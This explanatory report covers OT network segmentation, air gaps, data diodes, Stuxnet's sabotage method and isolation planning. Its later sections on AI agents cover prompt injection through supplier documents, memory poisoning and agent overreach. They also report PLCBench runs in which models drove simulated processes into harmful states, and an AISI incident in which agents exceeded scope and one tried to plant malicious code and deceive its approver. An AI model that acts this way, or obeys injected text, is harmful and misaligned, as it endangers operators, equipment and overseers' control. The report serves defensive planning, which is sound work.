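CISA calls segmentation one of the most effective security controls in OT, and the Australian Signals Directorate describes isolation points between critical and non-critical networks as "highly effective". Neither agency gives figures or compares segmented sites with unsegmented ones, so their recommendations count as expert judgement, not as evidence of a measured effect. Such a comparison may well exist elsewhere.

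The judgement fits the known incidents. Maersk and TSMC had no internal boundaries that could stop a worm, and the intruders at the smaller Polish plant went around a firewall they could not log in to. These cases suggest that boundaries matter, but they also show that nominal boundaries often fail to contain an attack.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the Polish farms. The same intruders used the same methods on the same day, and the operators' computers survived where the administrator password differed from the usual one. This is evidence for separate credentials, consistent with the weight the calculation gives to logins, but it provides little evidence about firewalls.

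Published incidents cannot show how often segmentation works, because an infection that stops at the edge of one office rarely becomes public. The published record therefore probably makes segmentation look worse than it is. A simple comparison of companies could make it look better than it is, because a company that divides its network carefully probably also installs updates and trains its staff, so it would suffer fewer attacks even if the divisions did nothing. Insurers' claims records would have the same problem unless the insurer also knew about those other precautions.

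Simulations avoid this problem, but whoever builds one has to supply the probability of crossing each boundary, as in the calculation above. If a simulated firewall stops nine intruders in ten, that figure is an assumption and not a finding. The simulation can still show that a shared login matters more than a sixth firewall.

A site can also trace an intruder's possible routes on paper. *CISAF* (Liang, Mirkovic and Kocoloski, 2025) proposes a method for research computing facilities, which often have small technical teams and weaker monitoring than companies. The facility's team lists the losses it could not accept, works out which machines an intruder would have to control to cause them, and traces each step from the internet to those machines. It then notes which protections apply at each step and looks for paths with few or none.

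Liang and colleagues tried the method on SPHERE, a testbed where outside users run security experiments, and had a language model do the first pass. The researcher who reviewed the results disagreed with 124 of the 226 attack techniques that the model marked as exposed, but with only five of the 222 it marked as protected. The model often reported open ports that did not exist. Most of its mistakes were false alarms, which waste time but are safer than missed routes. The researchers still advise against relying on a model alone. Their method finds weak points in a design but does not measure how much a boundary reduces spread.

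Red teams, testers whom a company hires to attack it, could measure this more directly. If the same team attacked a site before and after the owner divided the network, the difference between the results would be a fair estimate of the effect for that site and team. TSA's pipeline rules already produce some of the necessary records, because they require companies to assess at least a third of their security measures each year and all of them within three years, and to report the results. The reports are confidential for security reasons. Even if TSA published them, they would include no undivided networks for comparison, because the rules require every company to segment.

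A single site can still replace some of the invented probabilities with observations. The Australian guidance recommends regularly testing whether machines in non-critical networks can reach those in critical ones. At the fictitious site, a technician could connect a laptop to the office network and try to reach the other 100 machines, avoiding scans that might take old controllers offline. If 15 responded, staff would know which 15 rules to examine. They would need to repeat the test whenever someone added an instrument, and it would miss any route that requires a stolen password.

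## Does an air gap hold, and how long can a site run cut off?

An air gap is a good defence against a worm like NotPetya, which spread over networks, because a laptop on the office network cannot reach an incubator that has no network connection. But people still have to carry computers and storage devices across the gap to program the equipment, repair it and copy its data. The malware in the best-known attack on industrial equipment probably crossed the gap this way.

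### How Stuxnet got in

Stuxnet is malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant fed a uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning rotors that separate out the kind of uranium useful as nuclear fuel. Its control systems had no connection to the internet, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

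A PLC has no screen or keyboard, so engineers write its program on an ordinary Windows computer, often a laptop, then connect that computer to the PLC. The earliest known version of Stuxnet relied on this routine, according to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). It could arrive on a USB stick inside a configuration file for Siemens controllers. When an engineer opened the file in Siemens' programming software, Stuxnet infected the computer, and from there it could change the program of a matching PLC.

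The version that appeared in 2009 could also copy itself, through routes including removable drives, local networks and the engineers' own project files. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* speculates that Stuxnet first spread over office networks, then reached an isolated programming computer on a removable drive. That computer probably could not contact the attackers, so they had put everything needed for the sabotage into the malware.

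Langner argues that the attackers avoided the plant's network defences by infecting its contractors. These companies had weaker security, and their staff were allowed to connect laptops to the most sensitive equipment. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. At one of them, somebody apparently plugged the same infected USB stick into three computers.

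Contractors probably carried Stuxnet out of Natanz as well, since they had other customers. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran.

### What it did to the centrifuges

The centrifuges at Natanz broke often, so the plant had a protection system. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the pipes and the others kept running. If the gas pressure then rose too far, another valve released the excess.

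The first version of Stuxnet attacked this protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the operators' screens looked normal and the software alarms stayed silent. It then closed valves so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out. Langner believes that it also altered the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the relief valves stayed shut. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it attacked only six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a module. This could have damaged many machines without making the operators suspicious.

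The protection failed because it ran on controllers that an infected engineering computer could reprogram. An incubator's high-temperature cut-off has the same weakness if it is part of the PLC's program. A separate thermostat that cuts the heater's power directly avoids this weakness because it has no program to change.

The 2009 version changed the speed of the rotors, which normally turned at 63,000 revolutions per minute. It commanded 84,600 for 15 minutes, then about four weeks later commanded a near stop and a return to normal speed over 50 minutes. Rotors vibrate when they pass through certain speeds, and each pass can break them. Albright and colleagues note that each attack may have ended before the rotors reached the commanded extreme.

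Operators probably saw a normal speed throughout, because Stuxnet had suspended the program that updated the reading. Like many accounts, *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes operators watching recorded data during the speed attack, but Langner found the recording only in the earlier pressure attack. In both attacks, operators who trusted the screen had no reason to intervene. Langner thinks staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

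### What remains disputed

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency told Albright and colleagues that up to 10% could fail in an ordinary year. With nearly 8,700 installed, that would be at most about 220 in three months, so the loss was unusually large. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. The inspectors' figures don't show the cause, and a badly made batch of centrifuges could also have failed.

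*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of damage from Stuxnet "circumstantial and inconclusive". Iran's production of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were failing. The Cato Institute reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years. The stockpile's growth does not rule this out, because it might have grown faster without the attack.

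Accounts also differ on who brought Stuxnet in. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* summarises a de Volkskrant investigation, which claims that a Dutch engineer installed a water pump carrying the malware. Langner objected that a water pump cannot hold a copy of it. Earlier reports described an Iranian engineer and a USB stick. Both versions involve a person or an object that the plant had let in, which is the useful point for a site's owner. Most accounts attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, but Aanonsen warns that the available sources are opaque and selective.

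Stuxnet may not have been the first malware built for physical sabotage. *Fast16* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security company SentinelOne has identified Fast16, malware from 2005 that altered the results of high-precision calculation software. *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) considers it almost certainly state-sponsored and quotes a description of its possible effects, from faulty research results to catastrophic damage to equipment. Fast16 is more relevant to a laboratory than Stuxnet because a technician could carry an altered result into an isolated network on a clean USB stick, and a malware scan would find nothing wrong.

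### Gaps that people and cables bridge

Few sites will face an attack as elaborate as Stuxnet, but removable media remain a concern. In the CI Fortify guidance of July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that isolation raises the risk, because staff have to carry data that used to travel over the network. Many sites scan USB sticks on a dedicated computer before use. That computer may stop receiving updates when the site disconnects, which would make it worse at recognising new malware just as staff rely on it more.

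A small calculation for the fictitious site shows how the risk accumulates. Suppose staff carry files into the laboratory three times a day for 90 days, and each transfer has an invented probability of 1 in 1,000 of bringing in malware that the scan misses. The probability of at least one infection is

$$1 - 0.999^{270} \approx 24\%.$$

One transfer a day would lower it to about 9%. Combining files into fewer transfers is therefore worth some inconvenience, provided staff also transfer fewer risky files.

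Some air gaps exist only on the network diagram. At the smaller Polish heat and power plant, for example, a cellular link bypassed the firewall. The CI Fortify guidance tells owners to look for mobile, satellite, radio and Wi-Fi links, remote access that suppliers keep for emergencies, and cloud services, including those sold as "private". After disconnecting, staff should keep testing whether either side of the gap can reach the other, since somebody may reconnect a cable to get a job done.

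Researchers have also made infected computers signal across air gaps with sound, heat, light or stray radio waves. These channels matter less here because they are usually slow, work only over short distances and need malware on the isolated computer first, which would probably arrive on a USB stick or laptop.

### What a data diode can replace

A data diode can carry some of the data that staff would otherwise move by hand. In a common design, a light source on the sending side shines through an optical fibre to a detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source, so it cannot send anything back.

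Most network software relies on replies. Two computers normally exchange a few short messages, called a handshake, before one sends the other a file. The receiver then confirms what has arrived, and the sender resends anything missing. A diode lets the first message through but blocks the answer, so the transfer fails. The Australian Signals Directorate lists dropped handshakes as one way a badly deployed diode can harm operations, and tells owners to get expert help.

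The usual solution is a pair of helper programs. The one on the sending side gives the sender the replies its protocol requires and pushes the data through the diode. The one on the far side opens a new connection to the real recipient. The far side can't request lost data again, so the first program often sends everything more than once.

Suppose the 20 machines in the fictitious laboratory each send one reading a minute, or 28,800 a day, and the diode link loses one message in 1,000. The office would miss about 29 readings a day. If the helper sent each reading twice and the losses were independent, the office would miss about one a month. But if the receiving computer were switched off for an hour, both copies of that hour's readings would be lost, and the sender could not detect the loss. If the messages are numbered, office staff can see which ones are missing and look them up in the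 laboratory's own records.

Office software cannot request a temperature through a diode that only lets data out of the laboratory, because the request would have to travel in. A computer inside the laboratory has to collect the readings and send them out unprompted.

Reversing the diode would let software updates into the laboratory while preventing data from leaking out, but it would also let in an infected project file. Stuxnet could have done its damage behind such a diode, since it needed no outside instructions once it had arrived. A contractor carrying a laptop into the laboratory would bypass a diode facing either way.

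### Five steps to complete isolation

A permanent air gap is hard to work with, so CI Fortify asks operators of essential services to build OT networks they can isolate when needed. To make this possible, OT must not share switches, routers or computers with other networks, and nobody should be able to control its generators or backup power supplies from a less critical network.

The guidance illustrates a gradual disconnection with a fictitious electricity transmission company. The right-hand column adapts its five steps to the laboratory company.

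| Step | Electricity company | Laboratory company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers lose access to OT | Suppliers and staff at home can no longer log in |
| 2 | Staff on the premises lose remote access to OT | Scientists have to walk to the laboratory to use its screens |
| 3 | All connections between OT and other networks close | The office stops receiving readings, and a cloud-hosted agent stops working |
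| 4 | Lower-priority links to other organisations' OT close | The gas supplier can no longer read the carbon dioxide tank remotely |
| 5 | OT and other vital systems are completely isolated | The incubators and their utilities run without outside connections |

Operators should decide in advance what triggers each step. A warning about attacks on similar laboratories might justify the first, while a stolen administrator password for the office network might justify going straight to the third. The early steps cause little disruption, so managers can take them on weak evidence. Colonial had to decide under pressure, and it stopped the whole pipeline because it could not rule out an intruder in OT.

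The guidance also calls for operators to keep a paper copy of the plan. Maersk took about two hours to disconnect its global network, and staff may take longer if the instructions are on a server they have just cut off.

Disconnecting early is much better than disconnecting late. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the connection between infected computers and Stuxnet's operators. Langner points out that the malware already inside kept running, and the attackers could no longer change it. Isolating an infected site may therefore protect neighbouring sites without protecting the site's own equipment.

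For this reason, the Australian Signals Directorate also tells operators to prove that they can completely rebuild their vital systems. They need tested offline copies of each controller's internal software, settings and operating procedures, as well as spare parts that staff can reach quickly. Without a clean copy, operators at an isolated site could be left with a controller they no longer trust.

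### Services that nobody remembers until they stop

An incubator's controller may be able to hold 37 °C without the office network, but the people and programs around it usually need that network. The shared services that can help an intruder spread can also prevent a site from running alone, and they fail at different times.

| Shared service | What happens without it | When staff would notice |
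|---|---|---|
| Login | Staff cannot open the supervisory system | At the next login, or when saved credentials expire |
| Naming, which turns a computer's name into its network address | Programs cannot find one another although the cables work | Within minutes or hours |
| Time | Clocks drift, records disagree and some logins fail | After weeks or months |
| Backup and file storage | Staff cannot restore a controller's program | When a controller breaks |
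| Certificates, which prove a computer's identity | Some encrypted connections stop | When a certificate expires |

Clock drift is easy to overlook because it is so slow. A computer clock with a plausible error of 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day, or about 2.6 minutes over 90 days. Two such clocks drifting in opposite directions would then differ by just over five minutes, which is more than Windows login services normally tolerate. A local clock that every machine follows would prevent this.

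The remedy is to give OT its own copy of each service it needs. Operators then have to test isolating all their vital systems together, because the Australian Signals Directorate warns that testing only one or a few may miss dependencies. Suppose the laboratory's backup login server is in the production hall, and the production line's is in the laboratory. Each passes a test in which staff disconnect it only from the office, but neither can reach its backup once staff also disconnect the two from each other.

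The length of the test also matters. Disconnecting the site from the office network for an afternoon would expose a missing name server but not a certificate that expires in six weeks. Staff can find failures that take weeks to appear by checking expiry dates and stock levels on paper, which is easier than keeping the site disconnected for a whole quarter.

### Three months alone

The joint guidance refers only to an extended period, but the Australian Signals Directorate says Australian operators should be able to isolate their vital systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while keeping critical services running. Neither source presents trials showing that operators can do this. Three months is longer than the disruptions at Colonial, which lasted days, and at Maersk, where full recovery took nearly two months.

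A site can meet the target without running its normal business. Operators first decide which customers depend on them most and how much they have to deliver, such as a number of megawatts. The fictitious company could similarly decide to keep the irreplaceable cell lines alive and fill orders for patients already in treatment, and let new experiments wait. This greatly reduces the number of machines that have to work in isolation.

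Any automated process that crosses the boundary will probably become manual. Somebody would have to copy the list of orders into the warehouse each morning and bring the delivery records back. The company has to count these tasks to know how many people it needs.

The isolation applies only to data, so lorries can still make deliveries. If a full carbon dioxide tank lasts three weeks, the company needs four deliveries in 90 days, and staff have to read the gauge and order by telephone. In a national crisis, other companies would be ordering too. The joint guidance predicts that operators will compete for fuel, chemicals, repair engineers and incident responders, and it recommends checking in advance who has promised priority to whom.

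Isolation also creates security risks. Machines miss their updates, and outside specialists can no longer monitor the network for intruders. Missing updates matter less while outsiders cannot reach the machines, but they become dangerous again once staff reconnect the network. The company should therefore update the machines before reconnecting them, even though customers will be impatient by then.

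### Sites that cannot disconnect

The joint guidance makes an exception to full isolation for services that depend on the internet, organisations spread over many locations and equipment that needs a connection for safety. Operators in these cases should strengthen the boundary and prepare to rebuild quickly. They can also consider a cross domain solution, a specialised gateway that controls transfers between networks with different levels of trust.

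The owner of a cloud laboratory can isolate its incubators, freezers and ventilation even if the ordering service has to stay online. Customers send the laboratory experiments over the internet, but only its sales depend on them, and the equipment could keep running without new orders. The case for an exception is stronger for a network of small unmanned stations, where no one is present to take over when the link is cut.

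### When disconnection removes the agent

If the scheduling agent's model runs in the cloud, the agent stops working at step three of the plan. It may stop earlier if its only route in is a remote-access account. Staff might be expecting a cyber attack at that point and have the least time to plan their work themselves, so whatever replaces the agent has to be ready before anyone closes the boundary.

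The first problem when a site disconnects is unfinished jobs. A robot may have removed the old liquid from ten culture plates and be waiting for the command to add the new liquid. A truck may have left frozen product on the loading dock because the agent intended to send another truck for it. If there is time, staff should stop new jobs, let current ones reach a safe point and then disconnect. If there isn't, each job needs instructions for ending it safely, stored on a local computer.

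Staff also need access to the agent's records while the site is cut off. If only the provider's systems record which cells are in which incubator and when they last received fresh liquid, technicians would have to open the incubators and guess. A local database and a list printed every shift would prevent this at little cost.

Three replacements are possible.

| | Locally hosted model | Conventional automation | Manual work |
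|---|---|---|---|
| What takes over the planning | A model on a computer inside OT | A fixed timetable | People with a written procedure |
| What it needs on site | Suitable hardware, the model and all its tools | The supervisory system, PLCs and a current timetable | Hand controls, supplies and enough trained staff |
| Main advantage | Can adapt to new circumstances | Predictable and easy to test | Works without the control software |
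| Main weakness | Can still make an agent's mistakes | Cannot adapt to an unusual situation | Slow, and limited by staff numbers |

A locally hosted model preserves the most capability. The Advanced Light Source already offers its operators a model on a computer inside the control-room network, so the arrangement is practical for at least one large facility. But a smaller model may perform worse, as the local models did in the Imperial College heater simulation. Those models are old, and holding a temperature is a different task from planning a week's work, so a site should test the model it plans to use on its own work schedules.

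Hosting the model on site will not keep the agent running during a disconnection if the agent also relies on a cloud database, an online search tool or the office login service. Updates have to come in on removable media or through a controlled gateway. Once the agent can run locally, disconnecting the site no longer stops it, so staff need a separate way to switch it off if they suspect that its instructions or software are the problem.

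For most routine work, conventional automation is a better first replacement for the agent. Every evening, the cloud-hosted agent could send the supervisory system a timetable for the next three days. If the site were cut off, the robots would follow the last timetable they had received, and people would have three days to prepare the next one. Planning of new experiments would stop, but the robots would still supply the cells with culture medium.

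This works only if staff can trust the stored timetable. They can probably use it if they disconnected because a neighbouring laboratory has a worm, but if they disconnected because the agent behaved strangely, they need an older, simpler timetable that a person has approved instead. The simpler timetable might waste liquid by feeding every culture every two days, but that waste is acceptable for a few weeks.

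Manual work is still the fallback if malware infects the supervisory system, because the malware might also stop a local model. It also covers tasks that nobody foresaw when writing a timetable. At the fictitious site, people could not take over all 60 machines at once, so the plan has to list the ones they would let stop.

The company can test this in two stages. On an ordinary working day, it could block only the agent's connection and check whether the timetable takes over. Later it could repeat the test with every outside connection closed. A timetable that passes the first test can still fail the second if the program that runs it logs in through an office server.

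## What changes when an AI agent has access to several zones?

Closing the site's boundary stops a cloud-hosted agent, but in normal operation the agent has working accounts in the laboratory, the production line and the warehouse. Even if the firewall between the warehouse and the laboratory blocks all traffic, the agent still has a permitted conduit to each, because it reads the stock of frozen product in the warehouse and queues jobs in the laboratory. An intruder in the warehouse who can influence the agent can therefore influence what happens in the laboratory without any direct traffic between the two zones or any change to the firewall rules.

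Staff could easily miss this path when they review the rules, because the permissions to read warehouse stock and to queue laboratory jobs are each sensible and are on separate lines of the conduit list. To find the path, staff have to read the two lines together and ask what connects them.

An AI agent with access to several zones connects them, as do a production manager with accounts in each zone and conventional scheduling software. The software accepts only numbers in fixed fields, so a sentence in a delivery note cannot redirect it. The manager can read the sentence but would probably find it odd, and works only during the day. The agent can also read the sentence, and like the software it can act in every zone at any hour.

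The danger also depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only pick jobs from a fixed list can do less with an account than one that writes and runs its own programs, as the agent at the Advanced Light Source does. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on weaknesses in agent systems and sorts them by where isolation first fails: between the agent and its users, its tools, the actions it executes, other agents or its surroundings. A network diagram normally shows none of these boundaries. The survey concludes that developers have to build them into the system's structure, because instructing the model is not enough.

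### Error, misleading text, theft and overreach

Suppose the laboratory's supervisory system receives a job that sets an incubator to 42 °C. The job comes from the agent's computer, under the agent's account and in the correct format. There are at least four possible explanations.

If the agent has made a mistake, such as confusing the protocols for two cell lines, a second check has a good chance of catching it because nobody is working against the site. But an agent with access to several zones may already have acted on it in other zones, for example by reserving the filling line and a truck for cells that will not survive.

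Someone may have misled the agent through prompt injection, placing text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. The text could be in a supplier's data sheet, a delivery note or the comment field of an instrument record. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish them.

An intruder may have stolen the agent's account and sent the job without involving the model, in which case a better model would make no difference. Staff might notice that the job came from an unfamiliar computer, unless the intruder controls the agent's own computer.

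The agent may also have exceeded its task. If the company asked it to have a batch ready by Friday, it might free an incubator by sending another team's cultures to cold storage. It would then be using its access in a way the company never intended, even though it understood the request and nobody misled it.

| Explanation | Who or what chose the command | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent, by mistake | Correct the job and everything that depends on it |
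| Prompt injection | Whoever wrote the text | Remove the text and any copies in the agent's stored notes |
| Stolen account | The intruder | Cancel the account's passwords and keys |
| Overreach | The agent, in pursuit of its assigned goal | Withdraw the permissions it misused |

When an agent issues a strange command, staff may need to replace a stolen password or delete misleading text the agent read, and neither fix solves the other problem. They will rarely know at first which problem they have, so they should suspend the agent's access to every group, not only the one where the command appeared. They also need the agent's records, including what it read before it acted.

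Monitoring for unusual commands is less helpful for a scheduling agent, which sends different jobs every day, than for an incubator, whose traffic is repetitive.

### Why segmentation does not stop prompt injection

A firewall blocks an intruder who tries to connect to the laboratory, but prompt injection doesn't need that connection because the agent fetches the injected text itself during normal work. If the text is in a data sheet that comes from an approved supplier in an approved format, deep packet inspection would classify it as an ordinary document. A data diode that lets documents into the laboratory would also let in the data sheet.

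Jing and colleagues cite experiments in which text planted in an agent's memory continued to influence it after the original exchange had ended. At the fictitious site, the agent might save a note from a supplier's data sheet that a certain cell line grows best at 42 °C and apply it three weeks later. By then the supplier may have corrected the data sheet, so staff who checked it would find nothing wrong.

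The survey also covers attacks whose steps look harmless individually but not together. For example, the agent might move the backup vials of a cell line to the loading dock for a stock count, then cancel the truck due to return them to the freezer. A supervisor who saw either job alone would probably approve it. The two jobs also affect different parts of the warehouse system, so they might never appear on the same screen.

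These experiments show what is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens at working sites. A laboratory whose agent reads only numbers from its own instruments faces much less risk than one whose agent reads email, web pages and suppliers' documents.

### How much the agent adds to the spread

In the earlier calculation, an intruder in the office reached 30 of the site's 120 machines on average when each group had its own firewall and login. Now suppose the intruder can also capture the agent, by theft or by misleading it, with an invented probability of 0.5. This gives the intruder the agent's three groups, or 60 machines, as well as the 20 in the office. The intruder still has a probability of 0.1 of entering each of the other two groups, so the expected number after a capture is

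$$20 + 60 + 2 \times 20 \times 0.1 = 84.$$

If the capture fails, the expected number is 30, as before. Overall it is

$$0.5 \times 84 + 0.5 \times 30 = 57.$$

The average almost doubles, and the probability of losing at least four of the six groups rises from under 1% to just over 50%. The probability of losing all six rises much less, to about 1 in 200, because the agent has no accounts in building services or utilities. It was about 1 in 5 with the shared login service. Keeping the agent out of the groups that supply the site's power and carbon dioxide is therefore valuable even if access would help it plan slightly better.

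Better firewalls would again help much less than making the agent harder to capture. Halving the probability of crossing each boundary would lower the average from 57 to about 54, while halving the probability of capturing the agent would lower it to about 44.

In the calculation, an intruder who captures the agent gains full control of the three groups. This overstates the risk from an agent that only writes schedules, because an intruder could use it to set the incubator to 42 °C but not to install malware on its controller. The result is more accurate for an agent that can run its own programs on the machines it manages.

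### One agent for each zone

The company could replace the single agent with three, each with an account in only one group. Whether this helps depends on how an intruder could capture them.

| Arrangement | Expected machines reached | Probability of losing all three groups |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 30 | 0.1% |
| One agent with three accounts | 57 | 50% |
| Three agents that the same text would mislead | 57 | 50% |
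| Three agents, each captured independently with probability 0.5 | 57 | 17% |
| Three agents, only one of which an office intruder can capture | 39 | 0.6% |

If the three agents use the same model and read the same documents, one piece of text may mislead them all, in which case the site gains nothing from having three. If the captures are independent, the average is still 57, because each group is as likely to be compromised as before. But one capture no longer compromises every group, so the company is more likely to have a working laboratory or warehouse left.

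The average falls only if separation also makes some agents harder to capture. If only the warehouse agent reads customers' orders from the office and the other two receive no text from there, an intruder in the office can capture only the warehouse agent, and the average drops to 39. The company should therefore list what each agent would read before buying a second one.

The result of 39 also assumes that a captured agent cannot mislead the others. Jing and colleagues describe experiments in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others in normal messages. The company could reduce this risk by allowing only a product code, a quantity and a date in each message. An agent could still send a false quantity, but the message would have no free text field for instructions.

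Separate agents also coordinate less well. A single agent can see that a warehouse freezer has failed and delay the filling line within seconds. Three agents have to message one another, and each keeps its own copy of the plan. In the home-automation system studied in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), three agents on three computers worked out the state of shared work from messages and stored full copies of files. They changed these copies independently, and nothing in the system detected the conflicts.

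At the fictitious site, the laboratory agent might move a harvest from Wednesday to Thursday while the warehouse agent's copy of the timetable still listed Wednesday. A truck would arrive before the product was ready, and there might be no truck the next day. A single shared timetable would prevent this, but all three groups would then depend on another service. Each agent should be able to change only its own group's entries.

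The home system also had weak protection against impostors. The record of who had sent what was complete for 100 commands from properly behaving agents. But when the researchers sent commands with a false sender or no sender, or replayed old messages, the program that relayed messages accepted them all. An agent's command took about 0.12 seconds to produce a confirmed change in a device, too little time for a person to intervene. In another episode, obviously forged messages led an agent to distrust the whole channel. It refused its operator's genuine commands until an administrator confirmed them through a separate messaging app.

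This was one small installation of lights, switches and sensors. An industrial site could require digital signatures on its messages, but Zhan and colleagues did not find such protection in the open-source agent software they used. A laboratory that builds its agents from similar software may therefore have to add it.

For this site, separating the warehouse agent from the other two is probably worth the effort, since the warehouse needs only a few numbers a day from the rest of the site. The laboratory and the production line depend on each other more closely, so one planner could read from both and send proposals to a command gateway in each. The gateway is a fixed program that passes only commands that meet set rules.

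### From a network connection to physical harm

The PLCBench trials also show what a captured agent would add. AI agents with network access to a PLC caused sustained harm in 75 of 240 runs. The trials tested five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, on every combination of four PLCs and four simulated processes. Each run allowed up to 100 actions and one hour.

Zhou and colleagues recorded how many runs reached each stage:

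| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Obtained a valid reading | 142 |
| Changed a value in the PLC | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process used | 137 |
| Held an abnormal condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

Almost no failures came between an agent's first valid reading and its first change that mattered. In 141 of the 142 runs in which an agent could read from the PLC, it also changed a value. The controllers were deliberately left writable, so other sites may do better, but a company should not assume that an agent given a connection for reading cannot also write.

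Unfamiliar equipment caused most of the early failures. On two of the PLCs, agents obtained a valid reading in 118 of 120 runs, compared with 24 of 120 on the other two. Zhou and colleagues also ran the four processes on a software controller that used one common protocol. In all 60 of those runs, agents changed a value that the process used, and in 30 they sustained the harmful condition. The researchers therefore regard obscure protocols as a source of delay rather than a lasting defence.

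An agent that works at the site has already passed this stage, because engineers have set up and tested its connection. An intruder who took control of the agent would start much closer to the harmful condition than the agents in the trials did.

A scheduling agent often needs detailed process readings to plan, so the intruder might also gain these readings, which made agents in the trials more successful. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping access to detailed monitoring data separate from permission to write. The fictitious company could do this by having one agent analyse the incubators' full records and another, which sees only a summary, queue the jobs.

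The overall success rate was 31%, but it varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models each succeeded in between 5 and 15. Even GPT-5.5 was inconsistent, succeeding in all three attempts for only nine of the 16 combinations of PLC and process. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the trials may understate what an attacker could now do.

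Some of the successes also exposed gaps in the protection programmed into the PLCs. In the heating process, the harmful condition began at 130 °C, but the automatic trip acted only above 135 °C. Agents that changed a relevant value kept the temperature in the harmful range for 30 seconds in 20 of 36 runs. In a mixing process, the protection against a high liquid level adjusted the inlet and drain but not the heater, so a tank could be both too full and too hot. An incubator with a cut-off at 45 °C would have a similar gap, because a night at 42 °C could kill the cells without triggering the cut-off.

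The trials gave the agents a connection to the PLC, and no operators were there to oppose them. The processes were simulated, so the trials could not measure damage to equipment.

### Results on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied the earlier part of an attack. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent tries to get from a first foothold in the network to its goal. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

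In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had not completed Cooling Tower. The model got stuck in the range's IT sections, so the result was little evidence of how well it could attack OT. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 did not complete the range either. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in three of ten attempts, the first completions by any model.

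Cooling Tower went from unsolved to solved within weeks, although no new model was released in that time. But AISI describes the ranges it used then as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has access. Three successes in ten attempts show that a model can complete such an attack, but they don't establish a 30% success rate at a waterworks with staff on duty.

AISI's most recent range result is relevant because the network was divided, although it was an office-style network rather than an industrial one. The range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate login domains for general business, for managing the company's computers, and for research and development. The agent has to gain administrative control of the research domain. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contains no deliberately planted route.

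OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 1 December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

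This weakens the case for relying on separate logins alone. They still slow an intruder down, and 15 hours may be enough for a security team to notice the intrusion and disconnect the laboratory. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and the computers lacked the latest security updates.

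Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at NCSC, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But according to Help Net Security, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, found in September that the model's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. The two evaluations do not necessarily conflict, because they used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

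In January 2026, intruders used Anthropic's Claude to identify monitoring screens at a Mexican water utility but failed to breach its operational controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The article does not explain what stopped them, so the case is only weak evidence for segmentation. The 90% figure in its headline comes from a security vendor and refers to attack plans, not attacks carried out.

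### Boundaries that were not closed

A misconfigured router in Zero Energy also let the models reach internal services that should have been accessible only after compromising other machines. AISI had built the range with a specialist security company, and NCSC had helped to review its design. A laboratory with one part-time network administrator can make the same kind of mistake. Mathur reports that AISI plans stronger network isolation in the next version and will test agents from both outside and inside the network.

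Internet access was off during those runs but on during an earlier evaluation in July 2026, when agents took actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

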